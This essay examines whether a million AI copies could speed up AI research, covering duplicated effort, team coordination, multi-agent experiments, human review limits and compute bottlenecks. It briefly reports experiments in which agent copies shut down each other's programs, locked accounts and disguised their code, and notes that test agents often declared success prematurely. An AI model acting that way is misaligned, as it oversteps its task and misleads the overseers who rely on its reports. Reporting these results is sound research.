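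### Making the copies differ

A developer can do a lot to reduce this sameness because it controls what every copy sees. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) had a model propose five broad directions for a task, then divided 150 attempts evenly among them. They also told the model to make each answer stand out from others it might give. Using both steps gave the best combination of variety, quality and token use of the methods they compared. The instruction to stand out increased variety and automatic quality scores even on its own, and used only about 10 per cent more tokens.

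The tasks were short stories, slogans and new uses for everyday objects, where an unusual answer is often a good one. In AI research most unusual ideas fail, so spreading the copies out could also send many of them to worse problems. But Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increases variety, so results from a model's default behaviour probably understate what a well-organised group of copies could do.

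A developer could also train each group of copies on different material, or reward them for ideas that are good and rare. This would take compute, and the groups would no longer be exact copies. They could still share most of what the original model had learned.

Copies could also keep a common record of what they have tried. Bisht and colleagues propose a central registry of AI-generated hypotheses for science as a whole, and a single company could set one up much more easily. The record would be especially useful for failures, which scientists rarely publish. In one experiment that Bisht and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model partly on unpublished failed attempts to make certain chemical compounds. The model was better than experienced chemists at predicting which conditions would work. The record should reduce accidental duplication, though the copies would have to spend time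 reading it.

AI use seems to have narrowed science only modestly so far. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as others, while AI use reduces the range of topics studied by about 5 per cent. But people still chose most of those topics, and they might not do so for a million copies.

New copies need no training, so a developer could add thousands of them to a promising project in an afternoon and move them elsewhere the next day, but this flexibility doesn't change λ.

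### A million copies at three values of λ

The table compares a million copies with one copy of the same quality, assuming that λ stays constant over that whole range. The second column gives the speedup a single copy would need to supply as much research labour as the million.

| λ | A million copies equal one copy working | Gain from adding a second million | Copies needed to match one that is ten times as fast |
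|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63 times as fast | 23% | about 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 times as fast | 41% | 100 |
| 0.8 | 63,000 times as fast | 74% | 18 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 1,000. The estimates of how many human-speed copies one company could run differed by a factor of about 110, so λ is the larger source of uncertainty. A λ near 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for copies that a developer has deliberately made different from one another, but nobody has measured it.

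For a company that already employs 1,000 equally good researchers, a million copies would multiply research labour by about 8 if λ is 0.3, 32 if it is 0.5, and 250 if it is 0.8. Even an eightfold increase would be huge for any human organisation.

The value of λ also affects how a developer should use its chips. In Dean's choice between 440,000 slow copies and 1,000 copies that are 30 times as fast, the fast copies supply nearly five times as much research labour if λ is 0.3, 1.4 times as much if it is 0.5, and less than a quarter as much if it is 0.8. A developer that expected copies to duplicate much of each other's work would therefore run far fewer than a million, even if it had the chips for all of them.

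## Coordination in large teams of people and of AI agents

Copies that divide up a project also have to keep one another informed. A team of *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten members, 499,500 for a thousand and about 500 billion for a million. If every pair in a team of a thousand needed one minute of conversation a week, each member would spend nearly 17 hours a week talking. In a team of a million, each member would need about 16,700 hours, roughly 100 times the 168 hours in a week.

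Organisations deal with this by making most of those conversations unnecessary. In a hierarchy, people talk mainly to their manager and the people they manage. If each manager has ten subordinates, a million people need six layers below the top. But news may pass through eleven managers to get from one end of the organisation to the other, and each will probably leave something out. Engineers also split products into modules and agree on how the parts connect, so each group can ignore the inner workings of the others, and shared standards let even strangers' work fit together.

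### Brooks's law

In the 1960s Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that took thousands of person-years and came out late. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he drew the lesson now called Brooks's law, that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". When people join, someone has to divide the work again, the existing staff have to stop to explain the project, and everyone then has more colleagues to keep informed.

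Brooks's law is narrower than people often assume. It concerns projects that are already late, where newcomers have little time to make up for the time spent teaching them, and Brooks himself called it an outrageous oversimplification. It doesn't imply that 20 programmers achieve less than ten if both teams start on the first day.

Open-source software projects publicly record who contributed what, which provides a lot of data on whether people in larger teams each produce less. *Big Data = Big Insights?*, by Gote and colleagues, used what they believed was the largest curated collection of GitHub projects for studying this. According to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), Gote and colleagues' models consistently showed individual productivity falling as teams grew. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues the opposite, that output can grow more than proportionally with the number of contributors.

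Some of the disagreement probably comes from which projects researchers chose, since extra members may help small teams but hurt large ones. An earlier study selected 58 of GitHub's most popular projects, all with more than 50 active developers, while a random sample contains mostly small projects. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) cites a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors that also found more than proportional growth.

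Adding people can increase a team's total output even if individual productivity clearly falls. If doubling a team makes each member 20 per cent less productive, the team still produces 60 per cent more. Averages for open-source projects also include many people who fix one thing and leave, while a core team may write up to 90 per cent of the code. None of these studies tests Brooks's claim, which would require comparing late projects that added people with similar ones that didn't.

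### Large teams and large fields in science

The best-known study of team size in research is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored a work as disruptive if later work cited it but not the earlier work it built on, and as developing existing ideas if later work cited both. As teams grew from one member to 50, disruption scores fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 50 for software and 30 for patents.

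Team sizes weren't assigned at random, so the kind of project could determine the size of the team. For example, a funder may wait until an idea looks promising before paying for 50 people to develop it. Wu and colleagues found that most of the difference remained when they compared the same people in smaller and larger teams, so differences in talent are unlikely to explain it. But a scientist might still save risky ideas for small projects. Critics of the measure also point out that longer reference lists push a paper's score towards zero regardless of its content. And an AI company may be happy with a workforce that mainly develops existing ideas, because much of its progress comes from making known methods work at a larger scale.

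Crowding can also affect whole fields. Johan Chu and James Evans, in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a subject produced more papers, a larger share of citations went to work that was already famous. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that readers faced with too many new papers fall back on well-known ones, which makes it harder for a good new idea to get noticed.

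This is also a correlation, and older fields might slow down for other reasons. Copies can read faster than people and don't need to cite famous colleagues. But a million copies would still produce far more findings than any one of them could read, and the company would need a way to decide which to build on.

Having many researchers clearly helped the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA that ran from 1990 to 2003. More than 2,800 researchers took part, and twenty centres in six countries did the sequencing. They first mapped large overlapping fragments of DNA, so that each centre could work on its own stretch without waiting for the others. They agreed on a common standard of accuracy and released new sequences within 24 hours, so everyone could see what was finished. But a private company, Celera, produced a draft at about the same time with a smaller staff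 and a faster method, although it also used the public project's data.

### One agent or several on the same budget

Experiments with AI agents can avoid some of these problems, because researchers can give the same job to one agent or to many. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. It compared a single agent with agents that worked separately, agents under a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and agents that mixed coordination and debate, while keeping the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same.

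On average, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than the single agent, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better, since one agent could read company filings while another read the news. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. In one example, three agents split the job of making an object, but only the one that made it had useful work to do. On real software bugs, the teams did 2 to 15 per cent worse.

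Kim and colleagues found that extra agents helped less when a single agent was already good at the task, and tended to make results worse once the single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. They consider this their most robust finding. They also tested two models in teams of up to nine agents. One of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents and worse with more.

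The tasks were very small, with an average budget of 4,800 tokens. GPT-5 typically needs at least 100,000 tokens for software work that takes a person an hour, so the agents were sharing enough tokens for less than three minutes of human work. That leaves little for each agent after they have exchanged messages. The experiment is good evidence against dividing up small tasks, but weak evidence about research projects that take months.

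In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic describes a system that answers questions by searching the web. A lead agent plans the search and typically sends out three to five helpers. Anthropic reported that the system scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent on an internal test. It also used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent (about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent). On a public search test, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance, which suggests that much of the gain came from using more tokens. But a single agent can't always make use of more tokens, because it can work with only a limited amount of text at once.

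Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. In one experiment, Anthropic had separate agents plan, program, test and review, and they used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. The company now advises dividing work by the information it requires, so that the agent that writes a feature also tests it. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that for agents that serve users, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to use several agents instead of one.

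### Teams of up to a thousand agents

Teams of agents seem to do better on projects too large for one agent to keep in its working text. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a program that translates C code into instructions for a chip. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used hundreds of agents to write a web browser from scratch. The agents used trillions of tokens, according to Willison (2026) in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*.

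Teams of Anthropic's AI agents have twice rewritten the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The first run, in September 2026, used dozens of agents, and *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports a repeat with a thousand. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) covers two further tests, one on finding security flaws and one on making a game.

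| Task | Agents | Result | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 100,000 lines; can build the Linux kernel, with some outside help | two weeks, just under $20,000 |
| Web browser | hundreds | over a million lines; a prototype far from polished | close to a week, trillions of tokens |
| Security flaws in 15 projects | 45 | 266 flaws | 27 million tokens |
| Fantasy game | 10 to 80 | poor games at every team size | 12 hours per team |
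| Fermat proof, September | dozens | complete proof | 11 days, about 6 billion output tokens |
| Fermat proof, November | 1,000 | complete proof, one-seventh as long | 28.7 hours, about 2 billion output tokens |

Carlini's compiler agents worked well when the job consisted of hundreds of separate tests. Each agent claimed a failing test by writing a small file, which kept the others from working on it. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, a single large task, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so 16 agents did no better than one.

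Carlini got the agents making progress again by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. Different agents then encountered different bugs. This worked because a person found a way to divide the task and because a correct compiler already existed to compare against. New research often has no such reference. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created widely used compiler software, saying that the new compiler resembles what a strong undergraduate team might produce.

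Better organisation can make a large difference even when the model stays the same. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares how Cursor's old and new systems for organising agents performed at rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database, from its documentation. In the new system, planners divide the goal into pieces and workers carry them out. Using the model Grok 4.5, the new team passed 80 per cent of a hidden set of tests in four hours. The old team, with the same model and time limit, had so much trouble that Cursor paused it before the second hour. Lin suspects that teams help mainly because each agent can concentrate on the information it needs, and less because the agents work in parallel.

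The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem had similar trouble. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of each other's work. They succeeded after Anthropic gave them a shared graph that showed which statements still needed proof and how the statements depended on each other. In the November run, one lead and 999 helpers used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. They finished about nine times as fast as the September team and used a third as many output tokens.

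Not all of that improvement can be credited to the extra agents, because the November team also had a newer model, 60 statements that marked out the route, and 47 lemmas that the earlier run had already proved. Its agents averaged only about 70,000 tokens an hour each, while an agent writing non-stop at the 45 tokens per second of Dean's slow setup would produce 162,000. The average agent therefore probably spent more than half its time not writing, for example while waiting for Lean to check its work or for another agent to finish.

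In the security test, Anthropic compared its 45 cooperating agents with agents that each searched an assigned section of the code. The cooperating team found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the separate agents found about three. But roughly half of the team's flaws were outside the assigned sections, and within those sections both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Much of the team's advantage therefore came from being free to choose where to search. The team also kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, which is encouraging for tasks with many independent targets.

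The game was harder to divide, because each change could break another agent's work. With two older models, the share of changes accepted into the common version fell steeply as the team grew from 10 agents to 80. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only agents running Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

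*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that extra agents mainly help solve problems faster and do much less to help solve harder ones. Press reports credit a swarm of 10,000 agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This may be evidence against Naam's claim, but we can't tell how much the extra agents added without knowing how a hundred would have done.

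### Do copies coordinate better than people?

A good reply to this evidence about human teams is that copies could organise themselves in ways people can't. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025), Dwarkesh Patel argues that a company could copy its best engineers and whole teams that work well together, and replace thousands of middle managers with copies of its chief executive. Copies could pass on what they know without loss, and a central model could absorb what they all learn. They would also have no private interests to pursue at the company's expense. Patel presents this as speculation and is only "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

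Current agents have had difficulty sharing everything. Each new session on the compiler project started with no knowledge of it and spent significant time getting oriented. This is a smaller version of the training burden Brooks described, because a new copy already knows how to program but still has to learn the project. Carlini's agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about 14 read for each one written.

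Agents may also fail to share information even when they can. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of people make the same mistake, talking mostly about what everyone already knows. The Mythos 5 result suggests that better models could largely overcome this problem.

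Copies already merge their files fairly well. Carlini reports that agents' changes often conflicted, but the agents usually resolved the conflicts. Patel's idea of merging is much more ambitious. A central model would absorb the experience of all its copies, perhaps through direct changes to its weights. None of these runs involved that, and the agents exchanged code, notes and messages, much as human programmers do. Patel also thinks copies might benefit from exchanging tokens, which need not be words of any human language, instead of their internal numerical states. The narrower channel would force the sender to work out what matters.

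Copying a manager would avoid the need to find and train more managers, but each copy would still see only part of the project. Lin found that two planners unaware of each other sometimes designed the same thing in different ways. In the game experiment, appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. The lead agent in the thousand-agent proof did manage 999 helpers, but it had a list of milestones and a task that a computer could check.

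Copies of an AI researcher have no salary or promotion to protect, but their assignments can still bring them into conflict. Anthropic had three copies of one model rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The copies assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, locked accounts and disguised their own code. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of these conflicts ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or without a settlement. A company could avoid this particular clash by giving consistent instructions, but keeping them consistent gets harder with a million copies.

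When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Researchers who need the same chips for their experiments could have a similar problem, so a company would need firm rules about who can use them.

Coordination among AI agents could improve quickly. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI expects developers to replace teams coordinated through clever prompts with agents trained to cooperate. Epoch AI also points out that technology can increase the amount of research effort that people or machines can use at once. Cursor's progress with SQLite is consistent with this. The experiments so far give good reason to doubt that copies can coordinate without losing productivity, but much less reason to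 think that the loss will stay as large as it is now.

### When people have to check the work

A company may also want people to review what its copies produce, and people do not review faster when the company adds copies. Kalzumeus' *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) describes how an experienced programmer ran two or three agents at once in an ordinary terminal, about the most one person could sensibly manage there, and 100 or more with special software. But the programmer had to stop writing code and become a manager, and checking everything 100 agents write takes much longer than directing them.

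Cursor's agents converted part of the company's own product from one programming framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000 in just over three weeks. The new version passed its automatic tests, but Cursor said it still needed careful review. A person reviewing 500 changed lines an hour would need about 23 working weeks to read them all once. Cursor's newer system can record around 1,000 changes a second at its peak, too many for people to review one by one.

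Suppose a person can check a piece of research in only 1 per cent of the time it takes to do it. A thousand reviewers working eight hours a day could then keep up with about 33,000 human-speed copies working around the clock, or about 1 per cent of the 3 million Anthropic might be able to run. The other copies would have to wait, or the company would have to use their work without having it checked by a person.

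AI reviewers can take over some of this work, and in the thousand-agent run, an automatic classifier checked every command before execution. But reviewers based on the same model may make the same mistakes as the agents they review. Anthropic also warns that agents assigned to test others' work often declare success after one or two tests. A company could have people check only a sample of the work, or only the most important decisions. That would remove much of the delay, but the company would know less about what its copies are doing.

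Review is much less of a problem when a computer can check the result. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need about 13 years to read the 13 million lines of the September proof. Lean checks the reasoning instead, so people need only confirm that the proved statement is Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean cannot check whether a new training method will improve a large model, so the copies have to run an experiment to find out.

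## Experiments and computing power as a limit

No theory reliably predicts whether a change to a large neural network will improve it, so researchers train models with and without the change and compare them. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find out how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. They needed all those runs to establish the simple result that most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they had been trained on.

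A million copies could propose thousands of such changes in an hour. If the company had no more chips than before, most of the proposals would have to wait.

### Why small tests can mislead

Some ideas only work in large models. One of the five researchers Forethought interviewed gave two examples. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones, can fail at small scale and succeed with more compute. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. A company that tested these ideas only on small models might have dropped both.

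Many of the field's past gains seem to have depended on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to frontier-sized models. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit grows with scale produced a 2,700-fold gain, and everything else multiplied that by only about 2.6. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same team found efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for frontier models but only 1.5 a year for small ones.

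Small tests can still reveal some of these gains. If an idea saves 2 per cent of the compute at one model size, 4 per cent at ten times that size and 8 per cent at a hundred times, researchers can guess that it will save more in a frontier model. Copies could run many such series of tests and analyse them carefully. But this doesn't work for an idea that has no measurable benefit until the model is large.

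### How companies divide their research compute

AI companies spend only a small part of their research and development compute budget on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated this share for OpenAI from press reports and for two smaller Chinese developers from stock-market filings.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
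|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Besides experiments, the remainder covers generating training data and training models that the companies never release. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the spending. Even so, the figures suggest that experiments were already expensive in 2024, whereas Dean's forecast had assumed that training runs used far more compute than experiments that year.

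The share of computing power used to run copies is growing quickly. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

### A thousandfold rise in labour

Suppose a company's research labour rises a thousandfold, after any losses from duplication and coordination, while its experiment compute stays the same. Economists would estimate the effect with a *production function*, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Here the output is the pace of software progress, and the inputs are research labour (*L*) and experiment compute (*E*). All three start at 1.

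The simplest common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

pace = *L*^*a* × *E*^(1 − *a*)

The exponent *a* is labour's share. If *a* is 0.5, labour and compute have equal shares, and a thousandfold rise in labour multiplies the pace by 1,000^0.5, or about 32. Under this formula, the pace has no upper limit as labour grows, and researchers could double the labour to make up for the loss each time they lost half their chips. That is plausible for the first halving or two, but hard to believe when only a handful of chips remain.

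A more general formula lets us vary how well labour can replace compute:

pace = [*a* × *L*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *E*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

This is the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much a cost-minimizing company changes its mix of inputs when their relative price changes. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, the company will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and the scarcer one limits total output. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

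With ρ = −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83) and equal shares, a thousandfold rise in labour gives a labour term of 1,000^(−0.2), or 0.25. Compute hasn't changed, so its term is still 1. The average of the two is about 0.63, and raising that to the power −5 gives a pace of about 10. The first tenfold rise in labour makes progress 2.8 times faster, the second brings the total to 6 times, and the third to 10. As labour grows further, its term shrinks towards zero, so the average approaches 0.5 and the pace approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32, which no number of copies can exceed. This matches the Cobb-Douglas result only by coincidence.

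The table shows the same case for other values of σ, with equal shares throughout.

| σ | ρ | Pace after a thousandfold rise in labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | −∞ | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 330 | no limit |

If labour and compute are perfect complements, the scarcer one limits the pace of progress. If they start in balance, adding only labour doesn't speed up progress, because there is no spare compute for it to use.

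These results assume that running the copies takes no chips away from experiments. If the company used half of its experiment compute to run them, the pace would fall from 10 to about 6 at σ = 0.83, and from 32 to 22 in the Cobb-Douglas case.

Once labour is abundant, extra compute becomes very valuable. At σ = 0.83, tripling experiment compute after the thousandfold rise in labour would increase the pace from 10 to about 25. Achieving the same increase with labour alone would require about 2,200 times more labour on top of the thousandfold rise. Leading companies are adding compute quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

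### Estimating σ from companies' choices

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure σ for frontier AI research. They collected estimates of staff numbers, wages, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They measured how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to staff.

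In Whitfill and Wu's first version, the input is compute. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that the share of spending that went to staff fell. Companies do this when the inputs are substitutes, and they estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, the thousandfold rise in labour would make progress about 330 times faster.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Staff's share of spending fell, so companies were devoting a larger share to the input that was becoming more expensive, which they do when the inputs are complements. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero,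 so extra labour would achieve almost nothing.

It isn't clear which version to believe. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first were right, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed the estimate. But the second relies heavily on weak data. Their only figure for how a company split its compute between research and training was a press report that OpenAI's 2024 spending was in a ratio of one to three. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimate would change little, but they acknowledge that it could be badly wrong if the true ratio shifted over the decade.

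The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell to 0.89, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. Both versions of the estimate assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and chips, which may not be true in a young industry where companies can't hire or build data centres as fast as they would like.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that a company could randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute its teams get, then measure what each team achieves. Using copies for the extra labour would make this cheaper. A company could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill likewise argue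 that the debate depends on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

### What five researchers expected

Forethought interviewed five researchers about a 900-fold rise in labour, and they expected AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times faster. The first thought ten years of progress would take four or five years. The second expected five years of progress in 18 months, and the third expected 60 years of progress in three years. The fourth thought progress would be ten times faster at first, but that ten years of progress would still take three or four years. The fifth expected the first three years of progress to take one year, and ten years of progress to take one or two years.

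With equal shares, speed-ups of 2 and 20 from 900 times the labour imply σ values of about 0.5 and 0.93. These estimates are rough, and σ could be higher because some of the loss would come from duplicated work. The researchers were also judging AI progress as a whole, including the part that comes from larger training runs, which additional researchers can't easily speed up, so software progress alone might accelerate more than they said. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research, and the interviewers chose the researchers from their own professional networks.

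The researchers disagreed most about how much better the experiments could become. One thought eliminating bugs would save almost nothing, while two thought it could make the experimental part of a project up to five times faster. Estimates of the speed-up from running experiments at the smallest useful size ranged from 5 per cent to tenfold. One researcher argued that good researchers already choose experiments well, and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so copies that could pick those might learn much more from the same chips.

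The researchers also distinguished between small and large experiments. Writing the code takes most of the effort in a small experiment, and copies could write it much faster. A large experiment depends much more on the chips, and researchers have usually fixed most of the bugs at smaller scale before it starts.

### How low is the ceiling?

*AI 2027* already allows for limited experiment compute, so the disagreement is mainly about how much it slows progress. In a blog post, Epoch AI made the sceptical argument that labour and experiments are complements, as labour and capital are in many industries. Oberfield and Raval's study of American manufacturing put σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, at 0.7. At that value, and with equal shares for labour and experiments, even unlimited labour could make progress only about six times faster. New ideas also become harder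 to find, so progress would then slow. Epoch AI concluded that an acceleration based on software alone would fizzle out before making AI even ten times more efficient.

Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), first questioning whether evidence from factories applies. Studies of this kind typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and the argument extrapolates their results to a factor of a thousand or more. Published estimates of ρ for the wider economy also range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere from about 2 to 100. Epoch AI used the manufacturing figure only as a starting point because it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

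Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because companies need time to find ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory might take decades to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. This seems optimistic, because a new way of doing research would need testing, which would require chips.

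Factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas the copies might be much better or faster than current staff. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. If that is right, replacing average staff with the best would be enough to reach Epoch AI's ceiling, and making researchers more numerous or faster would add nothing. Few people would believe that, although a guess by eight people is not strong evidence either.

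Another reply is that the number of experiments researchers can run depends on software as well as chips. Forethought points out that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If an improvement halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can test twice as many ideas on such models. Research labor and experiments then grow together, so the argument for a fixed ceiling no longer works.

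A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to frontier scale matter. If the company uses its better algorithms to build more capable models with the same compute, each near-frontier experiment still takes as many chips as before, so the company can't run more of them. It could run more only if it kept working on models of the same ability. Davidson responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed. His response is a good objection to the strictest version of the argument, in which σ is near zero. But the number of researchers rose a great deal over the same period, so it doesn't show that near-frontier experiments are unimportant.

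Copies could also run smaller or fewer experiments. They could design each test more carefully, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better instructions for existing models. Davidson argues that a company needs only one of these routes to work. However, Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that most past gains were of the kind that small tests tend to underestimate. Greenblatt reportedly suggested an extreme case in which copies do a network's calculations in their heads, so the company needs no experiments. Labour could then, in principle, replace compute completely, but the copies also run on chips and would need far more of them than the experiments did.

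Davidson also estimates ρ from the maximum speed-up it implies. A maximum below 10 seems implausible to him even with trillions of superintelligent researchers, and one below 30 seems doubtful, so he thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. This range is compatible with Forethought's own interviews, where most estimates were 10 or lower, because those researchers were imagining 900 times as much labour of ordinary human quality. At ρ = −0.2, that much labour would make progress about ten times faster, and the maximum speed-up would still be 32.

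Greenblatt also objects that the ceiling depends on which input is scarce today. If the whole field were one slow researcher with all of today's chips, the same formula would imply that extra labour could never make progress more than about six times faster. Yet the actual field is obviously far more than six times as fast as that researcher would be. Because the formula treats labour and computing power alike, it would also imply that better computers would hardly help a field equipped with one abacus.

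Changing labour's initial share while keeping ρ at −0.2 shows the size of this effect. That share measures how much a little extra labour would help today.

| Labour's share at the start | Pace after a thousandfold rise in labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.33 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 97 | 3,125 |

The share therefore matters about as much as σ, although it has received much less attention in the debate. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, as is usually assumed, an input's share of spending equals its share in the formula. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would put the ceiling below 8. But if the best researchers are worth much more than their pay, or companies can't find enough of them, labour's true share would be higher.

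Davidson replied to Greenblatt that neither researchers nor computing power is a hard limit at present. Companies pay huge salaries for top researchers, and researchers keep asking for more chips, so giving the two roughly equal shares seems reasonable. One input would be a hard limit only in more extreme cases, such as the lone researcher, who would have no use for extra chips, or people with only an abacus, who would have little use for extra staff.

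Greenblatt also noted that over the 13 years to 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, and the labour by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, compute should have become so plentiful that companies spent a shrinking share of their budgets on it, but that share has grown. Davidson found this a convincing argument against a low σ between labour and raw compute. The argument is weaker if the important input is near-frontier experiments, because each one has become so much larger that their number has changed far less. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because of the same choice between raw compute and near-frontier experiments.

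In another of Greenblatt's examples, which is harder to answer, a company has OpenAI's chips, but its staff think a tenth as fast and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. It would probably make progress much more slowly, perhaps a tenth as fast. If slower and weaker researchers would slow progress that much, it would be a strange coincidence if faster and better ones sped it up by almost nothing. A defender of the low ceiling can reply that people have hired researchers up to about the point where chips become the limit, but then has to accept that the slow company would gain nothing from more chips. Both Greenblatt and Davidson find that hard to believe.

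Despite these replies, Davidson gave only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI software could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year on fixed hardware. He acknowledges that it isn't obvious how far this is from Epoch AI's view.

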